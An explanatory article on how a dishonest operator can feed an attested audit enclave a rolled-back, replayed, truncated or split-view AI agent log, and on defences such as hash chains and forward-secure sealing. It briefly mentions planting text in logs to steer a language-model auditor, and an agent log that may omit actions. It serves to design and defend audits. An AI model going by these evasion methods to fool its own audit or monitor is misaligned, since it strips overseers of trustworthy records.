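# Rollback, replay and truncation of agent logs given to audit enclaves

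## Agent logs, enclaves and attestation

Rollback, replay and truncation are ways of giving an auditing program an AI agent's log that is, respectively, out of date, used twice or cut short. An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by taking actions such as sending emails, running code, querying databases or making payments. The agent's log is the running record of those actions. The organisation that runs the agent (the operator) normally also stores the log, much of which is private. An operator that will not hand the log to an outside auditor may still let the auditor's program read it inside an enclave, which is a program or virtual machine whose memory and execution the processor protects from the machine's owner. The processor can then prove to the auditor which program ran, but this proof does not cover the log, which the operator supplies.

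### What a log holds and who writes it

An agent runs in a loop. Ordinary software sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with text or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the next prompt. Most log entries record one step of this loop. A model-call entry holds the model's version, the prompt and the reply. A tool-call entry holds the tool's name, its arguments and the result. An approval entry records who allowed an action and when. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks developers to capture reasoning traces, including the agent's rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

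Auditors depend on these entries because they cannot recover the history by rerunning the agent. The same model weights can produce different outputs from the same input (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, *AI Identity*, 2026).

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) includes two sample records made up for teaching. In the first, a document agent calls its email tool on 4 March 2026 at 10:02:14 on behalf of a named user. The record contains the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment and the number of a permission that the user had granted. The second record, for an email to a press address two days later, contains a confirmation from the agent's chat interface but no permission. An auditor needs this level of detail to check whether a person approved every external email.

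In the simplest arrangement, the agent's own process writes all of this to a file on the operator's machine. Such a file offers little protection. Even the Linux audit framework, which records system calls and is used by many organisations for compliance, keeps plain-text logs that an administrator can silently edit, according to *Right to History* (2026).

In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for agents to exchange messages that carry their own evidence, each tool call goes first to a separate signing program, which records a decision to allow, flag, ask or deny. The agent never holds a signing key. The signing program also grades the results, giving a lower mark to those reported by the agent than to those from a separate executor or gateway.

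In Zhao's example, three systems keep separate logs. The authorization server logged the user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged its call three seconds later, and the mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. If the agent misreports an email, the other two logs can expose it. But the same firm runs all three systems and exports their logs, so keeping separate logs protects much less against a dishonest operator than against a faulty agent.

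### The legal duty to keep logs

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will require some operators in the European Union to keep logs of "high-risk" systems, whether or not they want an audit. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification and recruitment, and Annex I covers products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Agents have no special status, so one that ranks job applicants can fall under the duty, but one that books meeting rooms does not.

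The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a high-risk system to technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after its sale and to monitoring its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. The Commission's *Article 26* page states that deployers, the organisations that use such a system, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Neither article requires anyone to show that a log is complete.

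These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, because technical standards and national authorities were running late. It did not change the wording of Article 12. Systems already on the market by the new dates come under the rules only after a significant design change, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without one.

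### Why an operator allows a query and keeps the log

A detailed log is sensitive because it can contain customers' messages, passwords that passed through a tool call, source code and the instructions that make the product work. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes the resulting choice for private data in general, where either the owner discloses everything or the outside party has to accept the owner's word.

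Rowstron's alternative puts the auditor's program in an enclave, where it may read the owner's files but may answer each question only with true, false, unsure or error. Each answer is one of four, so it carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A session of 40 questions therefore reveals at most 80 bits, too few to reconstruct a 256-bit key. This limit applies to a single session, so an owner who grants several sessions has to add up their limits. Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, and names logs as another kind of data it could cover.

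Likewise, an audit enclave for an agent's log runs the auditor's query over the log and releases only the result. Rowstron uses a language model as the auditor because the questions concern meaning, such as whether a piece of code implements a particular algorithm. A fixed query is enough for many questions about an agent, such as how many external emails lack a matching approval.

### Hashes, signatures and authenticated encryption

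A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string, which is 256 bits long in the common function SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway hashes each attachment, so an auditor can tell that the agent's record and the gateway's record concern the same file without opening the file.

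A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs data with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data.

Authenticated encryption uses a secret key to make data unreadable and add a short tag. If someone without the key changes the encrypted data, decryption fails. Tags and signatures stay valid as data ages, so a log that the operator signed last month still passes the signature check today.

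### Enclaves and their measurements

The usual technical term for an enclave is a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Some graphics processors, such as NVIDIA's H100, can join the protected area, so that a large language model can run inside it. The processor encrypts the protected memory and stops the host machine's operating system and virtual machine manager from reading it or interfering with the computation.

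An enclave protects a program from the rest of the machine, but it does not stop the program from sending data over the network or writing it to disk, as Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*. The operator therefore needs to know which code is running, to be sure that the audit program will release only the result. The auditor needs to know this too, to be sure that nobody has replaced the program with one that always answers "true".

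When an enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of its initial software and configuration, called the measurement. Any change to the code changes the hash. The measurement is useful only to someone who knows which code it corresponds to. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent with proprietary code can prove that particular code ran, but cannot use that proof to convince anyone that the code is trustworthy. An audit program's source therefore has to be open to both sides, which is why Rowstron publishes it in full.

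### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation is the procedure for obtaining and checking a measurement from a distance. The hardware produces a signed statement called a *quote*.

1. The auditor reads the source code of the audit program, compiles it and computes the measurement M that a genuine copy must have.
2. The operator starts the program in an enclave on its own machine. The hardware measures the program as it loads, and the operator has no say in the value.
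3. The program creates a new key pair inside the enclave. The private key stays there, and the public key, pk, goes out.
4. The auditor picks a nonce N, a random number for a single use, and sends it to the enclave.
5. The program computes R = H(N ‖ pk), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. It asks the hardware for a quote and places R in the *report data*, a field of 64 bytes on Intel's and AMD's processors that the program can fill as it chooses.
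6. The hardware signs M and R together with an attestation key that is tied to the chip.
7. The auditor checks that a chain of certificates leads from the signature to the chip's manufacturer, that the M in the quote equals the expected one, and that R equals the hash of the auditor's own nonce and pk.

Each check prevents a different attack. Without the certificates, the operator could run the program in a simulator and invent the quote. Comparing the measurements reveals a modified program. The nonce reveals an old quote, since nobody could have put N into the report data before the auditor chose it. Because R also covers pk, the operator cannot substitute its own key. Afterwards, the auditor encrypts questions to pk and accepts only answers signed with the matching private key. Shiina and colleagues build the same idea into TLS, the protocol that secures web connections.

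In Rowstron's protocol, the quote covers a ticket containing a 256-bit nonce, the time and the limit on questions. The party under audit generates this ticket, so that party can tell from the nonce that the quote is new. An auditor who wants the same assurance from the quote itself must also contribute a nonce.

Along with a nonce and a key, the program can put the query, the answer and the hash of the log it read in the report data. The quote then ties the answer to that log. Because the field is only as reliable as the program that fills it, the auditor checks M before relying on R.

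*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses such a binding for a language model that scores funding applications. A verifier checks the hash of the application the model read against the original file in the agency's submission system. An auditor of an agent's log usually has no original to check against, because the operator holds the only copy.

### Sealing

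An enclave's memory lasts only as long as the enclave runs, so after a crash or restart the program begins again from its initial state. To keep data across restarts, the program must seal it, which means encrypting it with authenticated encryption and then writing it to ordinary storage outside the enclave.

The key is difficult to manage because the same program must be able to recover it after a restart, but the operator must never obtain it. On Intel's SGX, the processor can derive the key from a secret in the chip and the enclave's measurement, so a different program, or the same program on another machine, obtains a different key. This works for a single machine. Shiina and colleagues run their agent service on several machines, so they give the key to a second enclave, which releases it only to an instance with the expected measurement.

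Sealing keeps the operator from reading or altering the stored state, but the operator can still delete it, or save old versions and return one after a restart. The old version decrypts without error because it is genuine. In *Nimble*, a design for a cloud service that detects such rollbacks, Angel, Basu and colleagues give the example of a counter that limits wrong guesses at a PIN. An attacker who controls the machine can make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the old counter and guess again.

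### Who has to trust whom

In the usual trust model, the auditor trusts the processor, its firmware and the manufacturer's keys. It also trusts the audit program, after reading the source or relying on a reviewer who has. The operator controls everything else, including the disks, the network and the scheduler that decides when the enclave runs. It can stop the enclave, restart it or start several copies at once. It can delay, drop or repeat messages, and it can answer the enclave's request for a file with any bytes it has. It cannot read the enclave's memory, change the running code or forge a quote.

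This model does not require the operator to keep the enclave running. Shiina and colleagues accept this and assume that a provider will avoid attacks that would show up as errors, because users would lose trust in the provider. They concede that users may be unable to tell such an error from accidental data loss. An auditor who gets no answer may likewise be unable to tell an attack from an accident.

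Shiina and colleagues' work and Nimble both exclude side channels, which leak an enclave's secrets through effects such as timing. Nimble also excludes attackers with physical access to the machine. Angel and colleagues write that recent enclave hardware from Intel, AMD and Amazon cannot withstand such attackers because its designers gave up some memory protection for speed. They consider this acceptable because customers who run enclaves in a provider's cloud have already accepted the risk. It is harder to accept in an audit, where the party under suspicion may own the server room. If the audit enclave ran in a third party's data centre, the operator would no longer have physical control of the hardware but would still supply the log.

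Trust in the audit program is also limited if it contains a language model. The measurement identifies the model and the code around it, but an operator can plant text in the files that steers the model towards a favourable answer, whereas a fixed query does not follow instructions in a log. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep planted text out without making the audit worse, and relies on a record of everything the model read, signed by both sides, so that the text remains as evidence.

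## How an operator can give an attested enclave a false log

Attestation covers the program but not its input, so a dishonest operator can leave the audit program unchanged and give it a false log. Suppose an agent that pays invoices wrote 1,200 log entries in March, each with a number, a time and a signature from the logging software. Entry 1,150 records a payment that nobody approved. In April an auditor runs a query in an enclave on the operator's machine to count the payments in the March log that have no earlier approval. The correct count is 1, but the operator has at least six ways to make the auditor receive 0 with a genuine quote.

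| Attack | What the operator does | Entries the enclave reads | Answer the auditor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Restores a backup made after entry 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 |
| Truncation | Deletes everything after entry 1,149 | 1,149 | 0 |
| Replay of a log | Submits February's log as March's | 1,050 | 0 |
| Replay of a result | Sends the attested answer to an audit of 27 March | None | 0 |
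| Omission | Lets the agent pay without logging the payment | 1,199 | 0 |
| Split view | Gives this auditor a second log without the payment | 1,200 | 0, while another party gets 1 |

### Rollback and truncation

The software that writes an append-only log adds entries at the end and never changes earlier ones. If the log is cut off after any entry, the remaining part, called a prefix, is still a valid log, because it starts with entry 1, no number is missing and every signature is correct.

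Let u(k) be the number of unapproved payments among the first k entries. An approval has to come before its payment, so later entries cannot change whether an earlier payment was approved, and u(k) never falls as k grows. In the March log, u(k) is 0 up to k = 1,149 and 1 from k = 1,150 onwards. The operator can therefore get a false 0 by giving the enclave any prefix shorter than 1,150 entries. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian et al., 2025) defines a rollback attack as one that changes disk reads so that they reflect only a prefix of the earlier operations. For an append-only log, this definition also covers truncation.

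To roll back a log, the operator copies its whole storage and later restores the copy. The copy includes everything that accompanies the log, such as an index or a signed log head (the number of entries and a hash covering all of them). These records match the restored log because the operator copied them all at the same time. To truncate a log, the operator deletes entries from the end of the current log. It can delete everything from entry 1,150 onward and keep the 49 harmless entries that the backup lacks, but it must also make the accompanying records match. If the logging software signs a head after every hundredth entry, and the audit program accepts only a log that ends in a signed head, the operator can present 1,100 entries but not 1,149.

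An operator can also roll back the log while the agent is still working. The agent then continues from entry 1,100 and writes new entries 1,101, 1,102 and so on. By the end of March the log may be of ordinary length, with the missing stretch in the middle of the month.

Operators also restore backups for honest reasons. If a disk had failed on 28 March and the newest backup ended at entry 1,100, the enclave would read the same bytes as in the attack. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, criticise earlier defences for treating every return to an old state as malicious. Their system, REBOUND, allows a restore if a policy authorises it, and a separate protected program records who ordered it and why. An auditor with this record could at least learn that a restore took place and ask what the log contained before it.

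### Replay attacks and replay for debugging

*Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, describes an early system for protecting a program's stored state and distinguishes rollback from replay. In a rollback attack, the attacker returns the receiving program's state to an old version, while in a replay attack, the attacker resends an old message to a program whose state is current.

An operator asked for March's log could submit February's instead. February's log contains no unapproved payment, and its signatures are valid because the agent did write those entries. An audit program that checks only signatures would count zero unapproved payments. The program can prevent this by comparing the entries' dates and the agent's identifier with those in the query. But the operator could still run a second copy of the agent in March under the same identifier, give it harmless work and submit its log.

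An operator can also replay a single entry. Angel and colleagues list, among the attacks on stored data, a provider reapplying a valid old request. In the payment log, the operator might copy a signed approval from earlier in the month and insert it ahead of the payment. This works only if the signature covers neither the approved payment nor the approval's place in the log.

The operator can replay an old result without starting the enclave. Suppose the auditor ran the same query on 27 March, when the log held 1,120 entries, and correctly received 0. The operator stores that response and returns it in April. The signature and measurement are still valid, but the auditor can detect the replay by sending a new nonce in April and checking that the report data covers it. The nonce does not stop any of the other five attacks, because the enclave does run in April in those.

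Engineers also use "replay" to mean re-executing a recorded run. They feed the recorded model replies and tool results back into the agent's software to find out why it made a mistake. This deceives nobody as long as the rerun makes no real payments and its entries stay out of the real log.

Memoir (Parno et al.) recovers from crashes by re-execution. After a crash, the untrusted part of the machine sends the protected program its last input again. Because the program is deterministic, the same input on the same state gives the same output and reveals nothing new. If the machine could send a different input instead, it could roll the program back and run it again on that input. Memoir therefore keeps a short summary of all past inputs in protected storage and rejects any resent input that does not match it.

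### Omission and split views

Omission happens when the agent acts, and the operator need not touch the log afterwards. The enclave reads all 1,199 entries that the agent ever wrote and counts them correctly. Zhao describes a similar case in which a signed and chained agent log passes every check and lists three external emails, while the mail gateway recorded four. Zhao does not decide whether the agent sent the fourth, because the gateway recorded only the account, which a person may have used. The agent's log could not show who sent it, so the remedy has to be a record that the agent's software does not write.

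Burke and colleagues add that an application can reorder or misdescribe entries in an audit log it writes itself. If someone had approved the payment a day late, moving that approval ahead of the payment would bring the count to 0.

In a split view, the operator keeps two versions of the log. It gives the full one to its own accountants, whose query returns 1. It gives the auditor a version in which entry 1,150 is a harmless database lookup and the log continues to entry 1,200. The operator needs the logging software's signing key or control of the software to do this, but it does not have to explain a log that stops early. Each audit passes on its own. The two parties can find the contradiction only by comparing hashes of what their enclaves read, so the part of the result each party receives must include that hash. In Rowstron's protocol, the detailed record of each answer is encrypted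 to the audited party's key, and that party decides who else may read it.

Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017), in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, describe the equivalent attack on a running service, in which a malicious server starts several instances of one enclave, gives each a different valid state and sends different clients to different instances. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, found that roughly 20% of 72 SGX-based proposals were insecure against such cloning, including some that protect against rollback.

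### Why the enclave cannot recognise an old log

Better programming inside the enclave cannot solve the problem. The argument compares two possible histories.

1. When an enclave starts, its memory holds only what its measurement fixes. Anything that an earlier run kept in memory is gone.
2. Everything that then reaches the program from outside passes through the operator, including the log, sealed files and the auditor's messages. The processor itself supplies only random numbers and keys, and neither depends on how long the log is.
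3. In history A, the agent stopped work after entry 1,100, and the operator honestly supplies all 1,100 entries.
4. In history B, the agent wrote 1,200 entries. The operator supplies the first 1,100, with any sealed files saved at that time.
5. The program receives the same bytes in both histories. If it returns 0 with probability p in history A, it returns 0 with probability p in history B.
6. The answer 0 is right in A and wrong in B. A program that always answers correctly in A therefore always answers wrongly in B.

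Zhao proves a general form of this result for audits. If two histories leave the same records and a claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule that uses only those records must return "undecidable". An audit program with no other information could therefore justifiably report "no unapproved payment in the 1,100 entries supplied", but not "no unapproved payment in March".

Several apparent defenses fail. If the program keeps a hash of the latest log in memory, the hash is lost on restart. If the program seals the hash to disk, the operator can return the old sealed hash along with the old log. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) states that after a restart, an enclave can check that it wrote the sealed state at some time, but not that this state is the most recent one. The auditor's nonce is new whether the log is current or old, so it shows only that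 the answer is recent. Even with a trustworthy clock, the enclave could not tell whether entries from the last days of March are missing, because the agent may have had nothing to do then.

An enclave can detect rollbacks more easily if it never stops. Chu and colleagues call a rollback "online" if the attacker attempts it while the program is running, and the program can catch it by comparing what it reads with hashes in its memory. In an "offline" rollback, the attacker crashes the enclave first, and after the restart the program cannot distinguish the attack from an ordinary crash. An audit enclave that starts after the agent wrote the log is always in this weaker position, because it has no hashes in memory from that time.

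The missing property is called state continuity, which means that a program resumes after an interruption in the same state as before. *Chimera* (2026), a recovery protocol for groups of enclaves, notes that current enclaves still lack this guarantee. To obtain it, the enclave needs information that differs between histories A and B and that the operator cannot rewind. This may be a protected hardware counter, the memory of other machines, or the memory of the people who use the service. The auditor's own notes also help. An auditor who wrote down on 27 March that the log had 1,120 entries would reject the backup with 1,100, but would still accept the log cut after entry 1,149.

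### Why encrypting or signing each entry does not help

Signatures on individual entries do not show where a log ends. The signature on entry 1,100 is valid whether or not entry 1,101 exists, so an auditor can verify 1,100 signatures without learning how many more entries there are.

Encryption fails for the same reason. The operator can delete an entry without reading it, and can use the date of the payment to estimate where to cut. The remaining entries still decrypt without error. Angel and colleagues therefore treat freshness as a separate requirement from the secrecy and integrity that authenticated encryption provides.

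Numbering the entries inside the signed data lets the audit program detect some deletions. If the operator removes only entry 1,150, the numbers jump from 1,149 to 1,151, and the program can reject the log. But if the operator removes every entry after 1,149, there is no gap. An operator that holds the signing key can also avoid a gap by deleting entry 1,150, renumbering the last 50 entries and signing them again.

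### Signal's limit on PIN guesses

The PIN counter in the encrypted messaging app Signal, which Angel and colleagues use as their example, is the standard case of a rollback outside auditing. Signal lets users who lose a phone recover their data by entering a short PIN. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so protecting the data depends on an enclave that counts wrong guesses and stops answering after a few.

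jlund (2019), in *Technology Preview for secure value recovery*, Signal's own account of the design, explains why the enclave cannot simply keep an encrypted table of these counts on disk, where an attacker with access to the server could copy it and restore the copy whenever the guesses ran out. With a limit of five guesses, 2,000 rounds are enough to try every four-digit PIN. The attacker never decrypts the table or breaks into the enclave.

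Signal therefore keeps the counts only in the enclaves' memory and copies them to other enclaves, so that one failed server does not erase them. But jlund calculates that if an operator could start 1,000 copies and stop them from sharing their counts of wrong guesses, a limit of 10 guesses would become 10,000. The enclaves therefore have to agree on each count before they answer.

Connell, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe a later version in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*. It still writes no sealed data to disk, which defeats what they call software rollback, where the attacker restores old files. An attacker with physical access can attempt a hardware rollback by replacing parts of the enclave's memory with their earlier contents. Signal's production design withstands this on up to two machines in a cluster at once.

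Other programs that enforce a limit are open to the same attack. In a lecture on *ROTE*, their protection system, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) use the example of an account with a balance of 300. Its holder pays out 100 and then 200, restores the first saved state and pays out another 100, for a total of 400. *MammothDP* (2026), a design for training models on private data in an enclave, considers the attack on a privacy budget, which caps how much all the released results together may reveal about any person. A server that gives the enclave an old sealed budget can spend that budget again. An audit enclave that saves its tally of questions to disk has the same weakness if the auditor runs the machine.

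### Detecting a rollback and resisting one

Chu and colleagues define two levels of protection. A program is *rollback-detecting* if it always detects rollback attacks. It may permanently lose its data, but it never continues on old data, so the attacker can only stop it from working. A program is *rollback-resistant* if it always recovers from an attack to a state it could have reached without one.

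An audit enclave that detects rollback would refuse to answer if given the backup from entry 1,100. One that resists rollback would fetch the missing entries from elsewhere and return 1. Detection is enough to keep a false 0 from the auditor and requires only a little trusted information, such as the current number of entries and their hash, whereas resistance requires a surviving copy of the log. The difference matters when the operator is under suspicion, because a refusal hides the payment as effectively as a false answer would, unless the auditor treats the refusal as a finding.

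ROLLBACCINE makes a virtual machine's whole disk resistant to rollback by copying writes to other machines. This protects whatever a program has written to disk, including a log, without changes to the program. ROLLBACCINE slowed database and file-system tests by at most 19%, except for a mail-server test that forced data to disk very often.

However, Chu and colleagues stress that rollback resistance does not make a program correct. Their example is a PIN checker whose author forgot the command that forces the counter onto the disk before the program replies. An attacker can crash the program before the counter is saved and guess again without restoring any old data. The payment agent has the same flaw if it sends the money before saving the log entry. If it crashes between these two steps, the log ends at entry 1,149, and a rollback-resistant system would correctly restore it to that point.

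## Hash chains, removed entries and lawful deletion

Signatures on separate entries do not tie the entries to one another. A hash chain does, because the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. For log entries e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, and a hash function H such as SHA-256, the rule is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where h₀ is a fixed starting value, often a row of zeros. The last hash, hₙ, and the number of entries, n, form the log head. Two different logs of n entries cannot have the same head unless somebody has found two inputs with the same hash. Equal heads would mean equal inputs to the last hash, so the last entries would have to match, and so would the hashes before them. The same argument then applies one step back, and so on to entry 1.

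### An edit breaks the chain, but a cut does not

A hash chain over five payments can be checked by hand with a toy hash. Each hash hᵢ is the remainder when 7 × hᵢ₋₁ plus the amount of the i-th payment is divided by 97, with h₀ = 0. This hash is easy to forge, so a real chain needs a function like SHA-256, but the links work the same way.

| Entry | Amount | Stored hash | Recomputed after changing payment 4 to 9 | Recomputed after deleting entries 4 and 5 |
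|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 62 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 90 | 41 | 57 | (gone) |
| 5 | 25 | 21 | 36 | (gone) |

After the edit, a verifier computes 57 for entry 4, but the log has 41, so it reports a break. The attacker can overwrite 41 with 57, but then entry 5 no longer matches. Repairing the whole chain changes the head from 21 to 36, and only someone who recorded the old head can then detect the edit.

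After the deletion, the attacker does not need to change any hashes. Entries 1 to 3 still give the stored values 40, 4 and 90, and 90 is the correct head of a three-entry log. Each hash depends only on what came before it, so the remaining entries contain no trace of the missing ones. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, therefore treats a cut at the end as detectable only by a party that holds a later entry.

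*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that allows or denies agents' tool calls and records each decision in a hash chain. Its verification program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break, with separate messages for a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash and a wrong entry hash. The chain has no secret key, so anyone with full control of the database can rewrite every row and produce a chain without breaks. Kodathala notes that only a chain head stored elsewhere would expose this.

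Chains can also break by accident. The verifier must hash the same bytes as the writer, but software can write the same JSON record with its fields in a different order or its numbers in a different form. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by using deterministic CBOR, a binary format with fixed rules for both.

### Erasing the key after each entry

An unkeyed chain gives little protection once an intruder controls the machine. A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute, but the intruder will find the key on the machine as well. Forward-secure logging limits the damage by changing the key after each entry and erasing the old one. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined the property in a 1997 report. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gave a full protocol, which they republished in a journal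 as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). It works as follows:

1. Before logging starts, the machine shares a random key A₀ with a trusted server.
2. For entry j, the machine derives an encryption key Kⱼ from the current key Aⱼ and the entry's type Wⱼ, and encrypts the data into Cⱼ.
3. It extends the chain: Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ, Wⱼ).
4. It computes a tag on the chain: Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ).
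5. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ and Kⱼ.

An intruder who arrives after entry t finds only Aₜ₊₁. The intruder cannot reverse the hash to recover Aₜ, and so can neither read the earlier entries nor forge replacements. The server still has A₀ and can recompute every key. Entries written after the break-in have no protection, because the intruder then controls what the machine logs.

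Schneier and Kelsey list, as one use of their method, a computer whose owner might later want to rewrite its history. This works only if the owner cannot copy the keys. An operator under audit may have controlled the machine from the first day and kept A₀. Even if an enclave holds the key, it must seal the key to disk so that the key survives a restart. An operator that restores the sealed file from entry 1,100 gives the enclave the key for entry 1,101 again, and can write a different history from that point. Forward security therefore constrains the operator only if something else stops the operator from rolling back the key.

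### Truncating a forward-secure log

Ma and Tsudik showed in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that these schemes do not stop an intruder from deleting the last entries, which are the ones most likely to describe the break-in. Each tag Zⱼ covers only the entries up to j. If the intruder deletes everything after entry k, the log ends with a valid Zₖ, and the server cannot tell how many entries there should be.

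Schneier and Kelsey had written that the server would notice deleted entries the next time it contacted the machine. The two positions are compatible because they apply to different moments. The intruder lacks the key Aₖ₊₁, so they cannot continue the shortened log or write a valid closing record after entry k. A server that receives the finished log will therefore detect the deletion. Until then, a log that stops at entry k looks like one from a machine that has had nothing to record since.

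Ma and Tsudik found a second weakness in how a verifier checks an unfinished log. In Schneier and Kelsey's protocol, the verifier recomputes the chain and asks the server to check only the last tag, since that tag covers the whole chain. An intruder can edit old entries, recompute the chain and make a valid last tag with the current key. The old tags are then wrong, but the server detects this only if it later receives the log and checks every tag.

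Their remedy for truncation is to keep one tag for the whole log. After each entry the machine folds the new MAC into a running value,

μᵢ = H(μᵢ₋₁ ‖ MAC(Aᵢ, eᵢ)),

and erases μᵢ₋₁, the separate MAC and the key. To shorten the log to k entries, the intruder would need μₖ, which no longer exists. The hash cannot be reversed to obtain it from μₜ, and the keys needed to recompute it are gone. The cost is that nobody can check a single entry without processing the whole log. Keeping the separate tags for convenience would bring the attack back, because the intruder could combine the first k of them, so Ma and Tsudik need a modified scheme for that case.

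Anyone who verifies the MAC version needs the starting key and could use it to forge a log. Anyone can verify the public-key version without being able to forge a log, but it is slower. On a 1.73 GHz laptop, the fastest of the three variants that Ma and Tsudik tested took 5.6 milliseconds to sign an entry and about 21 seconds to verify 10,000 entries.

In the March example, a running tag would stop the operator from cutting the current log after entry 1,149, because μ₁₁₄₉ is gone. It would not stop the operator from restoring the backup made after entry 1,100, which includes μ₁₁₀₀. Aggregation protects against an attacker who has only the machine's present state, but an operator can save earlier states.

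### Truncation of sealed logs in systemd-journald

systemd-journald is the logging service that most Linux distributions install by default. Since 2012 it has offered sealing, a form of forward-secure logging that an administrator can switch on. It changes keys by the clock, every 15 minutes by default, and not after each entry. A seal is a MAC over the entries since the previous seal, together with the number of the 15-minute period (the epoch) and a running seal number. The administrator keeps the verification key on another machine.

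Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, found that an intruder could truncate a sealed log and resume logging without the verification tool detecting it. The flaw, CVE-2023-31438, arose because journald moved to the next key without writing a seal when an epoch passed without entries, and the verifier accepted the gap.

Suppose an agent on such a machine makes an unapproved payment at 02:20, and an intruder gains full control at 03:05. The intruder deletes everything after the seal for 02:00 to 02:15, then lets journald continue with the key for 03:00. The verifier finds a seal for 02:00 followed by one for 03:00 and treats the 45 minutes between them as idle. All the MACs are genuine, and the seal numbers have no gap because the intruder gives the new seal the next free number.

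The same analysis found a worse flaw, CVE-2023-31439. The verifier rejected newer entries sealed with an old key but accepted older entries sealed with a new one, so an intruder could rewrite old entries and seal them with the current key. Another flaw is that the seals do not cover the index journald uses to find one service's entries, so an intruder could hide entries from a filtered search while leaving them in the file. An audit program that reads a log through an index would need to check the index against the entries or ignore it.

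The two researchers reported the problems in January 2023. The developers stopped replying in March without accepting that the problems were vulnerabilities. In June the researchers published their first analysis, *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, and in August they submitted patches. The developers merged the patches for the two more serious flaws, and systemd 255 included them in December 2023. SUSE, a Linux distributor, rates the truncation flaw at 2.3 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs high privileges on the machine. The US National Vulnerability Database rates it at 5.3. SUSE's reasoning suits most software but not sealing, which exists only to protect against someone who already has those privileges.

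Since version 255, journald writes a seal for every epoch, even an empty one, and the verifier rejects a log with a missing epoch. In the example, it would reject the log because the seals for 02:15, 02:30 and 02:45 are missing. The intruder cannot make these seals because journald has erased their keys. Dörre and Ottenhues prove that their own version of this scheme is secure if the underlying MAC is. Their version marks the last seal of each epoch as final and requires one such seal per epoch.

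The developers adopted a weaker rule. journald still writes an extra seal whenever it shuts down, without changing the key. If the machine had restarted at 02:50, the intruder could keep that seal, delete the entries from 02:50 to 03:00 and continue the log, because the 02:45 epoch would still have a seal. Under either rule, the intruder can also change anything from the epoch of the break-in.

### Counts, outside heads, closing records and heartbeats

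A log can include a count of its own entries. In Bellare and Yee's scheme, as Ma and Tsudik describe it, the machine ends each period with an entry that gives the number of entries in that period. A verifier can then detect a cut within a finished period, but not the removal of whole periods along with their counts. A total count stored beside the log doesn't prevent undetected removal either, since the operator can restore an old count along with the old log.

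Rolling back a log does not change a head hash that another party holds. The auditor who noted on 27 March that the log had 1,120 entries could check only its length. With h₁₁₂₀ as well, the auditor can recompute the chain over the first 1,120 entries of any later log and detect an edit to any of them, or a rollback after which the agent kept writing, without a copy of the entries. Later entries, such as 1,150, remain uncovered. Schneier and Kelsey also propose that logging machines send each other their current hashes and log the ones they receive, so that rewriting one log means rewriting several. An operator that runs all the machines can rewrite all the logs, so at least one machine has to belong to someone else.

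In Schneier and Kelsey's protocol, the machine closes a log by writing a final entry with the time and erasing its last key. After that, nobody on the machine can extend or shorten the log undetected. The machine also sends A₀ to the server when it starts the log, so an intruder cannot delete the entire log and pretend that it never existed. If the server's confirmation does not arrive in time, the machine writes an entry for an abnormal close, so that it and the server do not disagree about whether a log exists.

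An agent that runs for months has no natural point at which to close its log, and a crash leaves a log without a closing record just as an attack does. The operator can close the log every day and put its final hash in the first entry of the next one, but an auditor still has to know which days should have logs.

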